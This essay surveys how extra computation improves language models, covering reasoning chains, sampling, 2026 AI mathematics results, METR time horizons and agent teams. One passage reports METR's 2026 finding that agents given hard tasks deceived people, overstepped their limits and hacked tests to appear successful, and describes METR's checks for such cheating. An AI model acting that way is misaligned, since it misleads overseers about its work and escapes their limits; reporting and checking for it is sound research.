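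A language model is a stack of perhaps a hundred layers, and each forward pass goes through them once, from bottom to top. The model therefore does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is naming the capital of France or writing a hard proof. If it works something out near the top of the stack, the layers below can't use the result.

A model can carry out more steps in sequence by writing down intermediate results. To answer 37 × 48 × 29 straight away, it has to do both multiplications without writing down the intermediate result, and it may well get them wrong. If it first writes "37 × 48 = 1,776", every layer can use that number in the next pass, and the remaining problem, 1,776 × 29 = 51,504, is easier. With L layers and T tokens of working, the longest run of steps that depend on one another grows from L to about L × T.

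William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that thinking for longer can make a model more capable in principle. If its chain of thought may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, a model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that a model cannot do this in a single pass. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

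The practical gain was already large in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions in the prompt of PaLM, one of the largest models of the time, so that it would write out its own working. This raised its score on a set of school word problems from 18 to 57 per cent without further training.

A longer chain of reasoning also has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, a chain of 100 steps gives the right answer only 37 per cent of the time. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes does much better, but the models of 2022 and 2023 rarely did this.

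### More attempts, and search

A developer can also use the computation to make many separate attempts and then pick one. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. If the model makes 50 attempts, the probability that they all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so it succeeds about 92 per cent of the time.

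Without a checker, one answer still has to be chosen from the 50, of which two or three are right on average. A random choice is right 5 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt. Even with a fairly good checker, much of the gain is lost. If the checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, a random choice among the accepted answers is right about 34 per cent of the time.

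Taking the most common answer from many attempts often works, because right answers agree with each other and wrong ones tend to differ. It fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer. If about ten of 50 attempts make the same mistake and only two or three are right, the vote selects the wrong answer. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, on competition mathematics. At least one attempt was right on 82.9 per cent of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and on 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But when they chose one answer per problem, by vote or with a second model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

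The 92 per cent also depends on the attempts being independent. If "5 per cent" means that the model always solves the same one problem in twenty and never solves the others, 50 attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt would.

Search uses a checker to test a model's work before it is finished. A model that gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time will complete the whole proof correctly in one attempt out of 1,024, on average. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately, the model needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. This is possible in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a computer can check every line of a Lean proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean and, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Few other subjects have a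 way to check partial solutions.

### From a few thousand tokens to millions

Steinhardt observed in 2023 that models got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. A year later Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, put the useful length lower still, at hundreds of tokens. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, and his long essay predicted that by 2027 AI would look less like a chatbot and more like a colleague. He thought each token was already quite smart, so a model that could use more of them would improve enormously. His table converts tokens into human working time:

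| Tokens of thought | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week |
| Millions | Several months |

The conversion assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Steinhardt's rate, and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week. Aschenbrenner also used a result from the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play made up for training with a tenth of the computation. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would help about as much as 1,000 times more training, which he very roughly equated with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

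He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to catch its own errors, make plans and try alternatives. He was proved right about the method in September 2024, three months after the essay, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used "reasoning model". The training works like that for tool use, except that the model is rewarded for getting a checkable answer right, such as a number that matches the known solution to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests.

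DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the details of a similar method in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero, a version of its model, without worked solutions, rewarding only correct answers and the use of a simple format. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Training also strengthened habits such as rechecking work and starting again.

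As an exchange rate, the table has held up less well. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models for the British government, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* includes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Aschenbrenner's rate would make 20 hours equal to 120,000 tokens, which is 250 times too low. Across its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI puts a minute of human work at thousands of tokens, an hour at millions and a week at billions. (Those round figures climb too steeply for AISI's own fitted curve, on which tokens grow no faster than human time. A 40-hour week should then cost at most 2,400 times as much as a minute.)

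Some of the gap may come from counting tokens differently. An agent's total can include tool output and text that it rereads at every step, whereas Aschenbrenner was thinking of an internal monologue. Models did learn to use millions of tokens, as he hoped, but in software and hacking they use them to do roughly an hour of skilled human work rather than several months of it.

### How much more thinking buys

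OpenAI's figures for o1 show gains from both longer chains of reasoning and more attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the older GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a trained scoring model to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. OpenAI also plotted accuracy against computation and found that each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same number of percentage points.

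Because of this relation, the last few percentage points take a lot more computation. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Token prices have been falling, which helps, but they would have to fall a long way to offset an increase that large.

AISI's experiments give the same model different token limits, which separates the effect of longer thinking from the effect of a better model. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tests by about 25 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, allowing up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22 per cent. In AISI's own cyber tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens.

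Newer models gained more than older ones from the same increase in tokens. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Tests with a low token limit therefore underestimate newer models the most and make progress look slower than it is.

### The mathematics of 2026

Open research problems are a much harder test than competition problems, which have known answers and are designed to be solved in a few hours. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted the model's technique and disproved another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

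The next big result took far more computation. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow this. The result settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

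International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes, that output equals more than 10,000 years of full-time human thought. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. People at OpenAI chose the problem and first had about 100 agents work on an easier related problem about the Euler equations.

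A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The standard prompt told the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was "open", according to a line quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

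In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that those three hours used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so there were nearly eleven attempts for each of the 372. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost perhaps $1,000 to $11,000, still less than a mathematician's salary for a couple of months. Of the 372, OpenAI counted 63 per cent as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

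Aschenbrenner's table looks more accurate for mathematics than it did for hacking. It equates a few million tokens with "several months" of human work, and in mathematics that many tokens settled questions that specialists had worked on for years. The amount of human work that a given number of tokens can do evidently depends on the subject, and mathematics needs less of the reading, waiting and fiddling with software that uses up an agent's tokens in other subjects.

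One of the October results, which took more than the standard procedure, is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in the field. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the predicted number. Apart from some well-understood ones, the zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, at ½. OpenAI's model proved that none lies to the right of ⅞. This limits the error in the count of primes to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10¹⁶, those limits are on the order of 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. People edited the 199-page proof to make it easier to read, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased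 Model*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after about six weeks of work. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and several independent programs checked it the next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The reviewers also confirmed that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where agents had proved the wrong statements because problems were badly translated. Others soon cut the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

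thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints a letter in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", a number theory construction that stood in for a step missing from the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge did not yet understand the whole proof when he published it.

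djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during this wave of AI results. That is more than between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples can be easier to find than general proofs, because one is enough and a computer can often test it. But they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

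These results show that a model can now sustain a line of reasoning for millions of tokens and reach a worthwhile result, so Steinhardt's limit of a few thousand no longer holds, at least in mathematics. They don't isolate the effect of thinking time, because OpenAI's model was also new and presumably better at any length. Ruthenis had said that this kind of success in mathematics would be a reason to doubt the rest of his bear case. He could fairly reply that his argument is weakest in subjects where answers can be checked perfectly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* similarly suggests that a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

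### When longer thinking doesn't help

On some easy questions, longer reasoning makes models worse. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, showed this in July 2025 with questions that contained a distraction. In one, someone has an apple and an orange, there is a 61 per cent chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model has to count the fruit (the answer is two). Claude models that reasoned for longer were more likely to try to use the 61 per cent. The researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just due to hard questions taking longer.

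In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, they relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on plausible factors such as sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this, which suggests that the models could do the task but that longer reasoning had led them away from the right approach. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractions, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's usual solution.

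In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest versions, while reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both scored close to zero, even when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle.

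Alex Lawsen, with Claude listed as his co-author, replied within days that much of the collapse came from how the models were tested. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. The models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, which allowed less than two tokens per move. Some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, and Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one.

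The reply doesn't explain why models also failed with ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves and would fit within the output limit. A small error rate could explain that, since a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right will complete all 1,023 only about 36 per cent of the time. But it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do a 31-move Tower of Hanoi and not an 11-move river crossing, or why models wrote less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even with plenty of tokens left. The Tower of Hanoi is common online and the river puzzle is rarer, so familiarity probably played a part, much as Ruthenis would expect. An agent with tools can avoid the worst of these failures by writing and running a program, as a sensible person would for a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves.

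For everyday work, the most important limit on the benefit of longer thinking is that models often can't check their answers. When Zayne Sprague and colleagues compared answers with and without a chain of thought in 2024, they found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95 per cent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or answer. The figure is dated, because most of those models had no training in long reasoning, but the general pattern has lasted. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can run its code or test its attack and see what went wrong, and a model giving medical advice can't test its answers this way.

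## How long a task can an agent finish alone?

An agent that can run its own code or test its own attack can also keep working for longer, because it finds many of its mistakes before they spoil the result. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks an agent can complete, using the time a person would need rather than the time the agent runs. When an agent with a 2-hour horizon completes a 2-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

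### Turning success rates into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which starts by timing people. For most tasks, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours rather than 2½. The current set has about 230 tasks. The shortest are questions about programming syntax that take a few seconds. One of the longest, correcting the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours.

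The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h the odds are 1, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The number b sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the odds are 4, which is h ÷ 4^(1/b). The formula describes a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length.

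METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, succeeds 50 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 55 minutes and 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take them about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR reported that the best models of that time almost always completed tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about 4 hours.

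METR plots the 50 per cent horizon of each record-setting model against its release date. With the horizon on a logarithmic axis, the points lie near a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

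### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Most of these METR estimates appear in an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
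| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

People quote doubling times of both seven months and four months for this trend because growth has sped up, as the table shows. The horizon grew 120-fold in about four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, doubling every seven months. It then grew 180-fold in just under three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling in less than five months.

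METR revised its estimates in January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes, and the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. A later fit to METR's results, in a chart by Poleg, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

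The faster pace may not last. Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. While that share was small, companies could multiply it many times over without spending much more in total.

A doubling also isn't equally hard everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to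 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell in this easy range, so the gains since then, which fell outside it, are more impressive.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR needs plenty of failures to estimate where success drops to 50 per cent. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14½ hours, the figure he remembered, to 8 or 20. The choice of statistical model matters less. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at 8 hours lowers the 50 per cent horizon by only 10 to 15 per cent. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

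Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Many good programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to do it.

Estimates for the models released since then mostly come from other tests. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He extrapolated from the relation between such scores and time horizons in older models, and nobody has checked the estimate on tasks that long.

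### When would the horizon reach a month?

A working month is about 167 hours. From 16 hours to 167 is a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the date depends on the doubling time:

- At 110 days, the horizon reaches a month after about a year, in spring 2027.
- At 131 days, it takes 15 months, until summer 2027.
- At 196 days, it takes 22 months, until early 2028.

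All three dates are earlier than the one in the original paper, in which Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in March 2025 that agents would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. If Todd's estimate refers to a 50 per cent success rate, it is close to the slowest of the three lines, which reaches about 36 hours in November 2026. The AI Futures Project uses the same kind of extrapolation to estimate when its Automated Coder milestone will be reached.

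Steinhardt guessed that in 2030 models would be able to do several days of work without help. Models nearly reached that four years early on well-specified software tasks, where they had even odds of completing sixteen hours (two working days) of work. On some projects they had already passed it. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. By mid-2026 agents could complete versions that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Agents do well at this kind of work because they can run both programs and compare the outputs as often as needed. METR found them much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

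Steinhardt's guess was about models in general use, though, and he gave no success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is about 4 hours. His forecast clearly underestimated progress in programming, but it may not have done so for work that nobody can check automatically.

### How errors accumulate

Longer tasks, like longer chains of reasoning, give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't repair mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. So an improvement too small to notice on a short test can let an agent finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

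Fixing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 37 per cent. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools.

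A mistake can also make the next one more likely, because the model keeps reading its own earlier errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments where this happened to models that answered without a chain of thought. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it was allowed to reason before answering. Telling a model to reconsider is less useful, because the model may change right answers to wrong ones unless it has some evidence of which answers are wrong, such as a failed test.

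The philosopher Toby Ord turned the accumulation of errors into a one-line model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The success rate is then

½^(t ÷ h)

where h is again the 50 per cent horizon. A task twice as long as h succeeds a quarter of the time, and a task three times as long an eighth. Setting the success rate to 80 per cent gives t = 0.32h, so the 50 per cent horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent one. For 99 per cent success, the task has to be 69 times shorter than h.

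This fitted the models of early 2025 well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, 55 and 20 minutes, differ by a factor of 2.75. A model with a half-life of 55 minutes should complete 95 per cent of 4-minute tasks and 5 per cent of 4-hour tasks, which is close to what METR saw.

Ord's model fits the language models of 2026 badly. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the best public models that spring had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only a little over an hour, shorter by a factor of 8 or more. These agents do worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and should do better on very long ones. If the factor is 8 and the 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours, METR's curve gives a 28 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour task, while Ord's gives 6 per cent.

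The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result on only one task in 32.

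So an agent with a 50 per cent success rate can do some tasks and not others, rather than having an even chance at each one. How long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to whether the agent can do it. Ord pointed out that some spatial reasoning problems are trivial for people and hard for models, while models do other tasks in moments that would take a person a very long time. Mistakes made at a steady rate matter too, but a manager would learn more about whether an agent can do a job from its record on similar jobs than from the job's length.

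### Clean tasks, even odds and cheating

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and security, so a horizon of 16 hours does not carry over to law or accounting, as METR agrees. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from results on other benchmarks, using overall scores where only those were available. When tested on METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25 per cent of the full method. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

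The computer-use results fit this. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, even though the median task is at most a tenth as long as the best models' time horizon on software tasks.

Even within software, METR's tasks differ from ordinary work because they are self-contained, their instructions are complete and a program can mark the result. Real work often has to satisfy a person too. METR's *Notes* describe a study of bug fixes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. An agent can therefore probably take over less of a colleague's work than its horizon suggests.

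Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50 per cent bar. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if its work is easy to check, as with a program that has tests, because the user can have it try again. But retrying doesn't help with tasks that the agent fails every time.

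METR replies that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50 per cent one, so the required success rate affects the horizon's length much more than its growth rate. It doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because that would take far more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate. If one task in fifty is impossible, even a perfect agent scores 98 per cent. This is a good statistical reason, but it means METR doesn't estimate how long a task an agent can finish almost every time, which is what matters most to a bank or a hospital.

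In its 2026 risk report, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Some apparently successful runs on the longest tasks had in fact hacked the test.

METR checks for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss would inflate the estimate, especially for the longest horizons, where one task can change the result by hours. Counting every cheating run as a failure could also make the estimate too low, since the agent might have been able to complete the task honestly.

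### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, tried to test the chart against real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' agents. By his reading, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

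Naam compared this with the 80 per cent horizons that METR's chart would imply for current models. He projected those horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, which implies about 9 hours and 6 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the METR trend would predict. He concluded that, for real work, the charts overstated both the length of tasks that models could finish and how fast that length was growing.

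OpenAI's figures come from two posts. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explained how the company had an agent read through researchers' sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task and judge whether the task had succeeded. The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents finished on their own:

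| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

These figures are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. With each result at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the two October points reaches 50 per cent at about 2.2 hours and 80 per cent at about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure. Its slope is about the same as that of the METR curve whose two horizons differ by a factor of 8. Real tasks at OpenAI get harder with length at about the same rate as METR's tasks, but the horizons are much shorter.

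The same calculation for March gives about 13 minutes at 80 per cent and 51 minutes at 50 per cent. In seven months the 80 per cent horizon grew by only about a quarter, much as Naam says. The 50 per cent horizon, however, grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, a rate between METR's fast and slow trends. His claim that real progress is far slower than the chart suggests therefore depends on the success rate used. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the two bands, so the 50 per cent comparison is safer.

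The difference in level is real, but the two sets of figures measure different things, including whose time they count. METR times capable outsiders who have never seen the code, and it says its figures probably overstate the time a professional would need for the same work in a familiar project. OpenAI's figures are estimates for research tasks in its own systems. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to 10 times faster than the people METR times. If the full factor of 10 applied, his gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about 3 and 4. He rightly says that this can't explain the whole difference.

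Another difference is what counts as success. METR's agents get complete instructions and a task that someone has shown to be possible. A researcher may give an agent one vague sentence and add the rest later. OpenAI's September data included successes with and without help, and a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. Some interventions rescued a failing agent, and others probably supplied information that METR would have put in the instructions. A measure of what agents finish alone counts both kinds of task as failures.

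OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from researchers delegating different work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned what agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. Or they may now hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. METR's task set avoids this problem because it stays fixed between revisions.

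Naam's benchmark figures are projections. METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and the longer horizons for later models are based on the assumption that an old relation between two kinds of test score still holds.

Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with two days of ordinary work. But a gap in level doesn't by itself refute the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If agents improve at real work as fast as they do on the benchmark, their performance on real work lags by less than two years at 131 days per doubling, and by 2.7 years at 196. If the 80 per cent horizon keeps growing by only a quarter every seven months, the lag gets longer each year and Naam's larger claim is correct. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to show which will happen. Google's figures cover only one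 period, so they can't yet show a rate of growth. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) does also find that people remain involved while AI automates some parts of the research.

In OpenAI's data, agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The gap of 54 percentage points between monitoring a training run and writing code to run models was much larger than the 11-point drop in October between 2-to-4-hour tasks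 and 4-to-8-hour ones.

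## Do models achieve more by working in teams?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. One agent writing at the same speed would have needed a century to produce as much text. So a company has to run many agents at once for the largest jobs. It is harder to say whether a team also achieves more than a single agent would with the same amount of computation.

Two sets of predictions depend on whether models achieve more in teams. Kokotajlo predicted "bureaucracies", organised groups of model calls that could do what a single call couldn't. Steinhardt predicted 1.8 million parallel copies, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain runs 200,000. Those numbers matter most if the copies can divide up work as a company's staff does.

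### How agents pass work to each other

Agents normally communicate in text, with one agent's output becoming part of another's input. Suppose a lead agent is researching company boards and makes a tool call containing the instruction "List Intel's directors, with a source for each." The scaffold starts a second agent, the worker, with this instruction in its prompt. The worker reads 50,000 tokens of web pages and writes a 300-token report, which the scaffold adds to the lead agent's text. The lead agent never receives the web pages, so it can't detect that a source is three years old unless the worker includes that in its report.

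In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The amount of reading grows quickly with the size of the group, because each of n agents reads n − 1 messages per round. Five agents read 20 messages per round in total, and ten read 90. A shared notebook saves some of this reading, because agents write their findings and unfinished tasks in a common file and look up only what they need. In a population of peers, no agent is in charge, and each decides what to read and whether to reply.

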